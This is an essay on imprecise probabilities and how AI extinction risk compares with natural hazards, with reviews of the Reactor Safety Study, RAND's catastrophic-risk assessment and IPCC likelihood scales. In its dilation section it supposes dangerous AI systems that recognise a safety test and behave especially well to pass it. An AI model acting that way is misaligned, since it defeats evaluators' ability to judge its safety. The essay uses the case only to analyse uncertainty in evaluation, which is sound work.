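Forty years later, *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) described choices that many reasonable people make and that no probabilities can explain. An urn contains 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a marble at random, and each of four bets pays $100 if it wins.

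| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Number of winning marbles |
|---|---|---|
| I | Red | 30 |
| II | Blue | 0 to 60 |
| III | Red or yellow | 30 to 90 |
| IV | Blue or yellow | 60 |

Many people prefer I to II and IV to III, each time choosing the bet with a known number of winning marbles. Let r, b and y be a person's credences for the three colours. Under standard decision theory, preferring I to II means r is greater than b. Preferring IV to III means b + y is greater than r + y, so b is greater than r, and no credences can satisfy both conditions.

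The statistician Leonard Savage developed the criticized theory, which shows how to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences between bets. Savage himself chose this way and stood by his choices, even though they violated his axioms.

Not everyone does so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) cites experiments in which the pattern was rarer than psychologists had assumed. It also describes an explanation that needs only ordinary probabilities. In real life, people who offer a bet often know something the other side doesn't, so a cautious person may suspect that the unknown marbles will be the wrong colour.

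### Sets of probabilities

Although no single assignment of probabilities fits these preferences, a set of several might. A credal set is a set of probability functions that together represent one person's state of belief. Each function assigns an exact number to every claim the person considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion about everything. The lower probability of a claim is the lowest number that any function in the set assigns to it, and the upper probability is the highest.

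For the urn, all members give red a probability of 1/3, while their probabilities for blue and for yellow each range from 0 to 2/3. They all give "blue or yellow" exactly 2/3, because a member who gives more to blue gives that much less to yellow. Separate ranges for blue and yellow would not show this agreement, so a set contains more information than a list of ranges.

The upper probability of a claim is 1 minus the lower probability of its denial. Suppose that, among the probability functions in the set, the lowest probability for a claim is 10% and the lowest for its denial is 60%. The claim's probability then ranges from 10% to 40%. The gap of 30 percentage points is one measure of how far the evidence leaves the question open. With a single probability function, the gap is zero.

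Even when the probability of each risk is known exactly, the total can also be a range if the relationship between the risks is unknown. The chance that at least one of two events happens lies between the larger probability and the sum of the two. The risks in Ord's table combine to about 18% if they are independent. Without that assumption, the total could be as low as 10%, if the other catastrophes could happen only in futures where AI causes one too, or as high as 19%, if no two could happen in the same future.

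### A narrow range and a wide one

Rougier and colleagues' 95% range for supereruptions, from 0.21% to 1.9% per century, is narrow for this subject. The next table compares it with AI ranges from earlier sections.

| Event | Range | Top divided by bottom | What fixes the ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supereruption, per century | 0.21% to 1.9% | 9 | Counted eruptions, a statistical model and the choice of 95% |
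| Takeover by power-seeking AI by 2070 (Carlsmith) | 1% to 40% | 40 | One author's low and high values for six premises |
| Extinction from AI by 2070 (Freitas-Groff) | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 | 1,700 | The choice of reference classes |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 (2022 tournament) | 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 2.7 | 390,000 | The opinions of those who took part, without the top and bottom 5% |

The volcanic range also depends on choices volcanologists made. A 99% range would be wider, and including the longest return period from Mason and colleagues would lower the bottom of the range to 0.014%. An analyst can justify leaving that figure out because erosion has removed many of the older deposits, but nobody can give an equally good reason for removing 37% from the AI range.

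The volcanic range covers only the chance of a supereruption. If the share of supereruptions that end in permanent ruin could be anything from almost zero to 15%, the chance of ruin ranges from almost zero to about 0.3% per century. Ord's volcanic row therefore also needs a range whose top is many times its bottom, although that top is far lower than the top of any AI range in the table.

A range can also mean different things. The philosopher Isaac Levi called a credence "imprecise" if a person has an exact credence but can't identify it precisely, and "indeterminate" if the person's belief is itself a range. Philosophers now often use "imprecise" for both. Ord's remark that his figures could be a factor of three higher or lower fits either description. He may have an exact credence for AI that he has measured roughly, or his belief may itself be a range from about 3% to 30%. The tournament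 range could come from people who all had exact credences and disagreed with one another.

### Joyce's defence of ranges

The philosopher James Joyce published a full defence of imprecise credences in 2010. His central claim is that a person's credence should be no more exact than the evidence. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, quotes Joyce's earlier statement that the proper response to incomplete evidence is "to refrain from assigning precise probabilities at all".

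One example Elga takes from other philosophers is the chance of a nuclear attack on an American city this century. On Joyce's view, even a person with unlimited computing power would be wrong to settle on one exact figure, because our evidence doesn't determine one.

Joyce argues for imprecise probabilities using the difference between the weight and the balance of evidence. Suppose someone has watched a hundred tosses of one coin, about half of them heads, and knows nothing about another. A precise Bayesian, who has a single credence for each claim, may give heads 50% in both cases. With credal sets, the tested coin gets a range close to 50% and the unknown coin gets 0 to 100%. Alexander used similar coins to argue that one number is enough, but Joyce thinks that number leaves out a difference in belief. This difference could also justify preferring to bet on the tested coin.

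Other defenders point out that being undecided is different from being indifferent. An extra dollar on either of two bets is enough to decide the choice for someone who is indifferent between them, but a person who is undecided between a bet on blue and $30 in cash may still be undecided when the cash offer rises to $31. Standard theory requires everyone to have an exact price at which they would switch.

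The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a further argument that applies to return periods. A precise Bayesian who knows only that a quantity lies within certain limits might treat all values between them as equally likely. Suppose someone knows only that the return period for supereruptions is between 5,200 and 48,000 years. The median return period is 26,600 years if all return periods in that range are equally likely, but 9,400 years if all the corresponding annual rates are equally likely. The rate is the inverse of the return period, so a person who knows nothing more about one knows nothing more about the other. No single distribution can be uniform over both, but a credal set can include both of these distributions and many others.

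### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that people whose credences are ranges can't make sensible choices. Suppose someone's credence in rain tomorrow runs from 10% to 80%. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. A bookmaker offers A and then, immediately after the person accepts or rejects it, offers B. The person knows this in advance, cares only about money and learns nothing about the weather in between.

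For a credence p in rain, the average gain is 15 − 25p dollars from A and 25p − 10 dollars from B. As p rises from 10% to 80%, A's average gain falls from $12.50 to −$5, and B's rises from −$7.50 to $10. The committee members disagree about each bet, so the person seems free to refuse both. But someone who takes both wins $5 whatever the weather. Nobody with a single credence would refuse both, because A is worth taking below 60% and B is worth taking above 40%.

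Elga considers several ways to forbid this. The person could act on the middle of the range, 45%, but would have to value a ticket that pays $100 for rain at exactly $45, which brings back the precision the range was meant to avoid. A rule that refusing A narrows the range to between 60% and 80% would make B attractive, but by the same rule, putting on a rain poncho would have to make someone more confident of rain. The person could also plan to accept B after refusing A, or judge the two refusals as a single act. Elga replies that B has the same consequences whether or not anyone offered A earlier, so the earlier refusal should make no difference. He concludes that perfectly rational people have exact credences.

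Elga (2012) later corrected part of the argument in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepting that someone who always chooses the option with the highest worst-case average payoff avoids the trap. After taking A, this person would add B, because the two together guarantee $5 while A alone could be worth −$5. If they refused A, they would refuse B too and end up with nothing. They can foresee this, so they take both. However, following this rule sometimes means paying to avoid relevant information.

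Bradley and Steele (2014) reply in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people whose probabilities are ranges can make reasonable sequences of decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who can't rank two goods may also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off, so a parallel argument would show that all goods can be compared, which seems too strong a conclusion.

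Elga's example gives people who use ranges of probabilities a reason to consider connected decisions together. A ministry that voted on precautions against AI one at a time could reject two that were worth having as a pair. But the example concerns how to make decisions, and it doesn't show that the evidence about AI supports one exact probability.

### When learning widens a range

The philosopher Roger White raised a different objection in 2010. In his example, someone knows so little about a claim X that their credence runs from 10% to 90%. A friend who knows whether X is true writes the true statement, X or "not X", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false one on the tails side. The friend then paints over the heads and tails markings and tosses the coin, which lands with X showing.

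Before the toss, every member of the committee gave heads 50%. Consider a member who gives X a credence of x. The coin shows X if it lands heads and X is true, or if it lands tails and X is false. The chance of this is

½x + ½(1 − x) = ½.

The chance that the coin lands heads and shows X is ½x. Dividing this by ½ gives x, so after seeing X, this member's credence in heads is x. The person's credence in heads has gone from exactly 50% to a range of 10% to 90%, although they learned only that a fair coin had landed showing X. The range would have been the same if the coin had shown "not X". This widening is called dilation. White thinks it absurd, because a person who knows that they will have the wide range after the toss, however the coin lands, should have it already.

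The main reply is that each member has updated in the ordinary way. Once X is showing, "the coin landed heads" and "X is true" are either both true or both false, so each member now assigns heads the same probability as X. If "not X" is showing, the members that assign X a high probability assign heads a low one. The range of probabilities for heads is the same in both cases, but the sets are different, so the person's state of belief depends on which side is showing.

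This reply explains dilation but does not remove its drawback. A precise Bayesian never expects free information to make their decisions worse, but this doesn't always hold for someone who uses ranges of probabilities. Bradley and Steele, in *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, consider avoiding dilation either by changing how the set of probabilities responds to evidence or by allowing only sets in which dilation can't occur.

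Dilation could also happen in a safety test. Suppose that every member of an evaluator's committee gives an AI system a 50% chance of being safe. Some members think a safe system passes a certain test 80% of the time and a dangerous one 40% of the time. Others suspect that dangerous systems recognise the test and behave especially well, so they reverse the two figures. If the system passes, the two groups' credences that it is safe become 67% and 33%. If it fails, they become 25% and 75%. The range widens either way, even though the evaluator has more evidence.

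The width of a range is therefore an unreliable measure of the weight of evidence, as Keynes said of the margin of error. An AI range that widens from one edition of a table to the next could reflect real progress in research.

### When learning changes nothing

The opposite problem, inertia, affects people who start with the widest possible range of credences. Suppose that a discovery is 1,000 times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. It would move a range of 1% to 99% for the credence in danger to a range of 91% to 99.999%. But a range that included every number strictly between 0 and 100% would not change. A credence of one in a million would rise to about 0.1%, but a credence of one in a billion would rise to one in a million and replace it. Every credence in the range would be replaced by a lower one in the same way.

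The same would be true of natural hazards. Even 200,000 years of human survival could not narrow a set that included every prior, because some priors would give so much weight to a high extinction rate that luck would remain the most probable explanation for our survival.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two main replies to the problem of belief inertia. The statistician Peter Walley accepted that someone who starts in complete ignorance cannot learn, but showed that someone who starts only slightly less ignorant can. Other writers propose dropping from the set any credence function that gave a very low probability to what then happened. However, Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem is much more widespread if the set must contain every credence function compatible with the evidence. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise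 impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences avoids it.

Anyone who gives a narrow probability range for impacts or eruptions has therefore already excluded the priors that change least in response to evidence. That is reasonable, but they then have to say which priors to exclude for AI, where the evidence is much less helpful.

### Weight as resilience

Precise Bayesians agree that the weight of evidence matters but deny that representing it requires a range of probabilities. A person with exact credences also has exact credences about what they would believe after new evidence. Someone who has watched a hundred tosses of a coin will hardly change their credence in heads after one more, while someone who has seen none may change it a lot. The philosopher Brian Skyrms called this kind of stability resilience.

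The Beta distribution, a standard way of spreading belief over the possible values of an unknown rate, shows how it works. It has two parameters, a and b, which act roughly like counts of past trials with and without the event. The probability of the event on the next trial is

a / (a + b).

If the event happens, a goes up by one, and if it doesn't, b goes up by one. The table compares two people who both start at 1%.

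| | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(100, 9900) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability on the next trial | 1% | 1% |
| After one adverse trial | 1.98% | 1.01% |
| After one safe trial | 0.99% | 1.00% |
| After 100 safe trials | 0.50% | 0.99% |
| Chance of at least one event in the first 100 trials | 50% | 63% |

One adverse trial nearly doubles the poorly supported estimate but barely changes the well-supported one. The last row shows that, as with Alexander's coins, people who agree on the probability for a single trial can still disagree on the probabilities over many trials.

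Counts of supereruptions lie between these two cases. Lin and colleagues found three in 51,000 years of ice, so one more in the same ice would raise the estimated rate by a third. Adding one to the 42 eruptions that Mason and colleagues compiled would raise the rate estimated from their list by only about 2%.

The resilience of estimates of human extinction risk is hard to observe, because people can only see safe trials, and a single safe trial hardly moves either estimate. Near misses and smaller accidents have to substitute for the adverse trial. An estimate can also stay the same without being resilient. An AI estimate may remain at 10% for years because no informative evidence has arrived, then double when some does. Carlsmith's estimate roughly doubled within about a year of his report.

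Resilience also does not justify the choices people make with Ellsberg's urn. A precise Bayesian who treats blue and yellow alike assigns red and blue a probability of 1/3 each, and so should be indifferent between bets I and II, however fragile the figure for blue is. They can call the usual preference a mistake or attribute it to suspicion of the bookmaker. They could also change the theory so that resilient credences carry more weight in decisions, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that would depart from standard theory as much as credal sets do.

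### What a table could show

Either approach would be better than a column of numbers alone. The next table uses figures from earlier sections. Its AI range comes from all tournament participants, and its single AI figures are the superforecasters' medians.

| Event | As a range | As a single figure, with something that would move it |
|---|---|---|
| Supereruption in the next century | 0.21% to 1.9% | 0.59%, or 0.78% with one more eruption in the ice record |
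| Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 1 in 1.1 million to 1 in 2.7 | 0.225%, or 1% if artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 |

The ranges show immediately that the AI figure is much less certain, but they don't show whether the ends are as plausible as the middle. The single figures are easier to use in calculations, and readers can see from them what news to watch for. However, the author has to choose the news, and a different choice could make the same estimate look stable or easily changed.

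A third option is to describe the evidence in words alongside the probability. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends rating the knowledge behind a probability as strong, moderate or weak. It also explains ranges by comparing them to coin tosses. If an evaluator thinks the chance that an AI model gives false information is between 25% and 50%, they consider it at least as likely as getting two heads in two tosses and at most as likely as getting heads in one toss.

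Ranges remain a minority method in risk management. In *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, a review that began with about 370 publications, Kutej and Rass (2026) found that ordinary probabilistic methods still predominate. They left imprecise probability out of their main classification because they focused on methods in common operational use.

### Who chooses the range or the prior

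A range of 1% to 40% has two exact ends, so a reader who thinks 10% is an arbitrary figure for AI risk can object to both ends for the same reason. Making the ends vague only raises the question of how vague they should be. A Bayesian who uses precise probabilities must choose a prior's strength as well as its average. Beta(0.1, 9.9), for example, has an average of 1%, but one adverse trial raises that to 10%.

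An analyst who combines the two methods must still choose how strongly the priors can resist evidence. Consider the set of all Beta priors in which a and b add up to 2. Their probabilities for the first trial cover everything between 0 and 100%, yet evidence can still narrow this range because none of the priors resists it very strongly. After 81 harmless inventions, the highest count behind Freitas-Groff's estimates, the range for the next invention is 0 to 2.4%. If a and b may add up to 10 instead, the same evidence gives a range of 0 to 11%, only because the analyst has allowed priors that resist evidence more strongly.

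The choice hardly matters when there are enough counted events. After 100 events in 10,000 trials, the top of the range would be 1.02% for the set that adds up to 2 and 1.10% for the set that adds up to 10. Choosing a range or a prior therefore matters much less in estimating a well-recorded natural rate than in estimating the risk from AI.

Both approaches also need a list of what might happen. *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset*, an essay on the blog The Violet Hour, compares someone who calculates the odds of an opponent's poker hand with someone who has never heard of card games. The essay argues that the newcomer should learn the rules before assigning any probabilities. Kutej and Rass likewise treat ignorance of the possible outcomes as a separate condition, in which analysts can't meaningfully state even a plausible range. If a forecaster hasn't thought of the way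 AI would actually cause a disaster, every member of the committee has missed it too. The list for supereruptions is short, because a given century either has one or doesn't.

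## How official risk assessments report likelihood and quality of evidence

Governments publish risk figures for people who will act on them, so they have to decide how to show which figures are better supported. The US nuclear regulator got this badly wrong in 1975, when it charted the calculated risk of reactor accidents beside the risks of hazards with long records, such as earthquakes.

### A calculated risk among recorded ones

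The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated the danger to the public from commercial nuclear reactors. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people on it over three years. About 50 reactors were running, and none had melted its fuel in some 200 reactor-years, so the team had to estimate the risk rather than measure it. They used fault trees, together with event trees, which start from a fault and trace what could follow from it.

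Few people read the full study, but many read its Executive Summary, which opened with charts that plotted the yearly frequency of accidents against the number of deaths, from 10 to 1 million. One line represented 100 reactors, the number expected by about 1980, and others represented hazards such as earthquakes and meteors. The reactor line ran close to the one for meteors. According to the summary, non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times as likely as reactors to kill large numbers of people.

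It also listed the average person's yearly chance of dying from various causes. The last column below is not in the original.

| Cause of death | Chance per year | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 | 55,791 recorded deaths |
| Lightning | 1 in 2,000,000 | 160 recorded deaths |
| Accidents at 100 reactors | 1 in 5,000,000,000 | Calculation |

Rasmussen's team stated margins of error under the charts: a factor of five in either direction for the reactor probabilities, and a factor of 20 downwards and five upwards for the largest recorded disasters of other kinds. They therefore reported less uncertainty about the frequency of accidents that had never happened than about the frequency of the worst disasters on record. Ord's table has a milder form of this problem, because it gives every row the same uncertainty, a factor of three.

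### What the Lewis review criticised

In 1977, the Commission appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis after Representative Morris Udall complained about the study, particularly its summary. Their *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) assesses the summary, the numbers and the method separately.

The reviewers criticized the summary most harshly, calling it a poor description of the study's contents that had lent itself to misuse. The reactor line on its charts counted only people who would die soon after an accident and left out later cancers. A footnote disclosed this, but several critics of the draft had asked for the label "early fatalities" on the charts, and the staff ignored them. Critics had also asked the staff to correct the marks showing where each comparison line changed from recorded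 events to extrapolation. The staff didn't, so readers couldn't tell how much of even the natural hazard lines came from recorded events.

Lewis and colleagues could not decide whether the study's estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low, because they found errors in both directions. The study gave too little weight to fires and earthquakes, which can disable several safety systems at once, but it also did not account for operators' ability to improvise. Staff had saved the reactor by improvising during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The reviewers were certain only that the study's margins of error were too narrow, but they couldn't say by how much.

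Lewis and colleagues particularly criticised how Rasmussen's team calculated the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail to enter a reactor when needed. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 attempts. If rods fail independently, the chance of all three failing is one in a trillion. If a shared cause makes all three fail in 1% of the cases in which one does, the chance is one in a million. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures, one in a billion. The ordinary average is about one in 2 million, 500 times higher. Nothing in the engineering favoured either average, and Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind". Freitas-Groff's AI estimates also depend on which average is used, since his ordinary average was more than 100 times his geometric mean.

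For control rods, though, there was some experience to check against. In 659 reactor-years of operation in the United States and abroad, testers had once found a reactor's emergency shutdown system out of order. If each such fault lasts two weeks before a test reveals it, the system would fail about 6 times in 100,000 attempts to use it, which is four to five times the study's own estimate. This figure is imprecise because it comes from a single event, but the comparison shows that an analyst can check parts of a calculation against counts even when the final disaster has never happened.

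### The verdict on the method

The same reviewers called fault trees and event trees sound and wanted the Commission to use them more widely. They also defended subjective probabilities, without which the study could not have reached a numerical conclusion. They gave the example of horse racing, where the final odds express the opinions of experienced people and closely match the results over many races. They asked analysts to label such probabilities clearly and to take extra care where there is "no experience at all", as with a reactor's pressure vessel bursting.

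Where data were thin, analysts preferred an upper and a lower bound to a single number. The bounds had to be narrow enough to be useful, and analysts had to carry them through every later step of the calculation.

One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could give high confidence that the chance of a core melt was far below the upper limit set by operating experience. By 1978 the largest commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. That record alone rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 1% per reactor-year. The study's estimate was about 1 in 20,000, some 200 times lower, and only its calculation supported a rate below the 1% limit. Ord's estimate of total natural risk is likewise far below the upper limit set by humanity's survival.

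### What the Commission withdrew

On 18 January 1979, the Commission's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement accepting the review. The Commission withdrew any past endorsement of the Executive Summary and no longer regarded the study's figure for the overall risk of a reactor accident as reliable. It did not withdraw the study, and it supported wider use of the method in regulation.

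The instructions to staff, which Hendrie enclosed, allowed them to compare one possible reactor accident with another if the two were similar enough that gaps in the data would not spoil the result. Staff could compare reactors with other hazards only if they showed how wide the uncertainty was and mentioned how hard it is to be confident in an estimate "well below the values set by experience". Comparing similar accidents is safer because a mistake in the method may affect both estimates and partly cancel out. Comparing an AI risk estimate with an impact rate based on the crater record lacks this advantage, because the impact rate does not share the AI estimate's errors.

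The electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, agreed with most of the Lewis Committee's review but not with its neutrality on whether the study's risk estimates were too high or too low. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* argues that the study probably overstated the risk, and that if it understated the risk, it did so by less than a factor of four.

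Ten weeks after the policy statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. If the rate were 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt during the 659 reactor-years mentioned above would have been about 3%. The accident is some evidence that the estimate was too low, though one event can't establish a rate. It caused no immediate deaths, so it did not contradict the study's conclusion that most core melts would harm few people.

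Probabilistic risk assessment remained in use after the dispute, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission now gives it a major role in regulation, combining the calculated probabilities with engineers' qualitative judgement. The meteor comparison also lasted for a while. *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme about the Commission's change of mind, used it to sum up the study's main finding.

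### RAND's two columns

In 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for human extinction (Pielke, 2024, *Global Existential Risks*), which is narrower than Ord's definition. RAND carried out the assessment, which also supplied the impact and eruption rates used earlier. Willis and colleagues committed to estimating likelihoods only "where feasible".

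RAND's summary table covers six hazards and gives likelihood and quality of evidence in separate columns. The table below shortens the entries for four of them. Its last column is calculated from RAND's figures and assumes constant rates.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of evidence | Chance in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of about 3 km | Once in 10 million years | Geological record and observations of near-Earth objects | 1 in 330,000 |
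| Supereruption | Once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence that they occur, but incomplete records and limited knowledge of global effects | 1 in 500 |
| Nuclear war | From negligible to over 80% this century | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | From negligible to over 38% |
| AI-enabled catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain", and dependent on human decisions | Little empirical evidence and little rigorous modelling | None given |

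The layout avoids the main fault of the reactor charts by putting the evidence for the asteroid figure in the next column. It gives no rate for AI or pandemics. The row for pandemics describes what raises and lowers their likelihood, and it separates strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase from scant evidence about engineered ones.

However, the likelihood column measures different things in different rows. For asteroids and volcanoes, it gives the frequency of the physical event, regardless of the harm to people. For AI, it gives the likelihood of a catastrophe. An equivalent entry for AI would be the chance that someone builds a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

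A separate RAND diagram traces paths from a hazard through catastrophe and collapse to extinction. Willis and colleagues have high confidence that humans can recover from events short of catastrophe and that extinction would be permanent. They have medium confidence in what is known about recovery from catastrophes, because there are some historical examples. They have low confidence in every other step, whatever the hazard. The good evidence in the asteroid row therefore covers only how often asteroids hit.

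### A chart without likelihood

A second chart places the hazards by the quality of the evidence and by how far the consequences would spread, from regional to global. For this chart, Willis and colleagues split the six hazards into 13 cases. For example, they separate the local effects of a large eruption from its effects on the global atmosphere, and unaligned artificial general intelligence from AI's effects on existing risks. They describe their placement of the cases as qualitative.

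The split is useful because the evidence can differ greatly within one hazard. Geologists know much more about how an eruption affects its surroundings than about how it affects harvests on other continents. A single row for volcanoes, like the one in Ord's table, doesn't show this difference.

The chart has no axis for likelihood, so it can't show that, on RAND's figures, city-sized impacts are 100,000 times as frequent as global ones. It is meant to help officials choose a kind of response, and RAND's recommendations don't depend on whether AI is more dangerous than volcanoes. RAND recommends that governments write plans where the evidence is adequate, and use strategies they can adapt as events unfold where the uncertainty can't be resolved.

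### Why RAND did not focus on probabilities

Willis and colleagues expected readers to want probabilities, so they included a passage titled "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". Their first reason is the lack of evidence. AI risks are entirely novel, supereruptions are rare and long past, and extreme climate change results from processes that scientists understand poorly. Structured interviews with experts can sometimes replace missing data, but Willis and colleagues think interviews would probably be inadequate for very new risks. They would have low confidence in such a probability "derived from any source for the foreseeable future".

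The second reason is that the six risks arise from very different processes and are known through very different kinds of evidence. Comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". RAND therefore asked the same questions about each hazard: how it could unfold, what it would do, what people could do about it and how good the evidence is. The answers show which parts of a chain of events experts understand and where someone could intervene.

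The first reason applies much more to AI than to supereruptions, for which RAND gives an annual probability of 6.7 in 100,000. The second is a good argument against printing probabilities alone, but it doesn't justify leaving the number out of the AI row, because RAND's table has room for both a number and a description of the evidence.

Willis and colleagues write that human decisions can change the risk of nuclear war rapidly and that its true probability is not knowable. They say much the same about AI. Yet they report the range of published estimates for nuclear war, from negligible to more than 80%, which makes it harder to defend omitting such a range for AI. They could have included one without endorsing any of the figures.

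Their vocabulary may also mislead readers who know other work on risk. They use "aleatory" for uncertainty about things that are knowable in principle and "epistemic" for uncertainty about things that are not. Most analysts use the words almost the other way round, with aleatory uncertainty coming from chance and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of knowledge. On the usual definitions, uncertainty about the date of the next supereruption is largely aleatory, while uncertainty about whether advanced AI would be dangerous is mainly epistemic, and research could reduce it.

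### Confidence and likelihood on separate scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, also reports likelihood separately from quality of evidence. It rates its confidence in a finding on a five-step scale, from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how far experts agree. It expresses likelihood in terms with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. It generally states a likelihood only when its confidence is high. Under this practice, a claim about AI catastrophe would probably receive a low confidence rating and no likelihood, much as it did from RAND.

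The IPCC's likelihood terms are poorly suited to rare disasters. The lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers all probabilities from 0 to 1%. It would apply to seven of the 11 separate hazards in Ord's table, although the largest of those seven estimates is a million times the smallest.

The UK's National Risk Register has a similar limit. The 2023 edition placed emergencies on a grid with five bands of likelihood, the lowest covering anything under 0.2% over the assessment period, usually five years. At RAND's rates, a supereruption and a 3-kilometre asteroid would both fall in that band, though the eruption is more than 600 times as likely. That edition classed AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge instead of a sudden emergency. It described AI in words but left it off the grid, so readers can't compare it with the emergencies there.

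### Three parts of confidence

"Low confidence" can mean several things. Friedman and Zeckhauser divide confidence into three parts: the reliability of the evidence, the range of reasonable opinion, and how far new information would likely change the estimate. The table shows all three for two of the risks, using results from earlier sections.

| Part of confidence | Rate of supereruptions | Human extinction from AI by 2100 |
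|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the evidence | Dated deposits and ice layers, with gaps | Arguments and judgement |
| Range of reasonable opinion | Once in 5,200 to 48,000 years in one analysis, and up to 714,000 in an older one | A quarter of AI experts at 0.25% or less, and a quarter at 12% or more |
| Response to new information | One more eruption in the ice record would raise the rate by a third | Superforecasters' median rose more than fourfold if general AI arrives by 2070 |

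The parts affect decisions differently. If reasonable people disagree widely, a government that restricts AI has to justify the restrictions to many people who think the danger is tiny. If new information could soon change the estimate a lot, the case for funding research first is stronger, provided the results would arrive in time. In a survey experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser found that each part had its own effect on how national security professionals judged a proposed action, so a single label would have left out information they used.

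RAND's evidence column describes reliability, and its confidence ratings come close to describing how easily an assessment could change. It reports the range of opinion only in the row for nuclear war. Willis and colleagues explain that low confidence means that the current understanding "could easily change in the future", not that the probability is low. This warning matters for AI because a reader who sees a rate beside asteroids and only a phrase beside AI might conclude that asteroids are the real danger.

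### What a missing number costs

An official dividing a budget has to make the comparison that RAND declined to make. Suppose that FEMA could afford one of two programmes. The first would prevent a tenth of the deaths from a supereruption, and the second would cut by a tenth the chance of an AI catastrophe that would kill as many people. RAND's rate gives a 1 in 500 chance of a supereruption in 30 years. If saving lives is the only aim, an official who chooses the AI programme is acting as if the chance of the AI catastrophe over the same period is above 1 in 500. Either choice implies an estimate of that chance, but nobody can examine the estimate unless it is published.

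The official only needs to judge whether this probability is above or below 1 in 500, so even rough published estimates can help. In the 2022 tournament, even the superforecasters thought AI was about four times as likely to kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 as any supereruption is to occur by then, based on RAND's rate. An official could still prefer the volcano programme, but would have to believe that the superforecasters had overestimated the risk from AI at least fourfold, or that most of that risk lies beyond the 30 years.

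The Reactor Safety Study is the best argument for leaving the number out. Its figures circulated much more widely than its footnotes, and in 1979 the Commission had to send the Lewis review to every known recipient of the study. If a US government report gave AI a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, newspapers would print the 3% and few would print the evidence column. The bounds that Lewis and colleagues preferred might not help, because they had to be useful, and a range for AI could easily be too wide for that. But RAND's range for nuclear war is also extremely wide, and it at least shows that experts disagree and by how much. A range of published AI estimates, with each source named, would have done the same and been harder to turn into a headline than a single figure.

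A probability estimate alone would not settle the budget, because the decision also depends on what the money can achieve. RAND knows of no credible way to prevent a supereruption, so spending on volcanoes has to go to warnings, evacuation and recovery. For AI, Willis and colleagues list ways to prevent a catastrophe, including a pause in development until safety protocols exist, but they mark response and recovery as not applicable because nobody knows what form the disaster would take. They also point out that a government has to weigh the danger of AI against its benefits, while asteroids and supervolcanoes have none. Some decision-making methods can be used to find policies that work across a wide range of probabilities, which reduces the need for a single figure.

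RAND also recommends that the US government fund research to reduce the uncertainty about these risks. In ten years, readers could check whether the research on supereruptions had worked by seeing whether the range of return periods had narrowed. They could not check the AI research this way, because the AI row gives no range.

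## Deciding when one risk is well measured and the other is not

An official choosing between two programmes may need to know only whether a probability is above or below some threshold. When people argue for building advanced AI because it could protect humanity from asteroids and eruptions, the threshold is the break-even AI risk, which is the one-off risk from AI that equals the natural risk AI would remove.

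### The break-even AI risk

Let n be the natural risk of extinction per century, H the number of centuries that count, and a the one-off risk from building AI. Without AI, the chance that humanity survives all H centuries is (1 − n)^H. If AI removes the natural risk completely and brings no later danger of its own, the chance with AI is 1 − a. The two are equal when

a = 1 − (1 − n)^H.

The table uses two figures for natural risk per century. Ord's total is 0.01%, and the firm upper limit based on humanity's survival so far is 0.7%. Ord's figure also covers permanent collapse, but the example treats every figure as a risk of extinction.

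| Centuries counted (H) | Break-even if n is 0.01% | Break-even if n is 0.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.9% |

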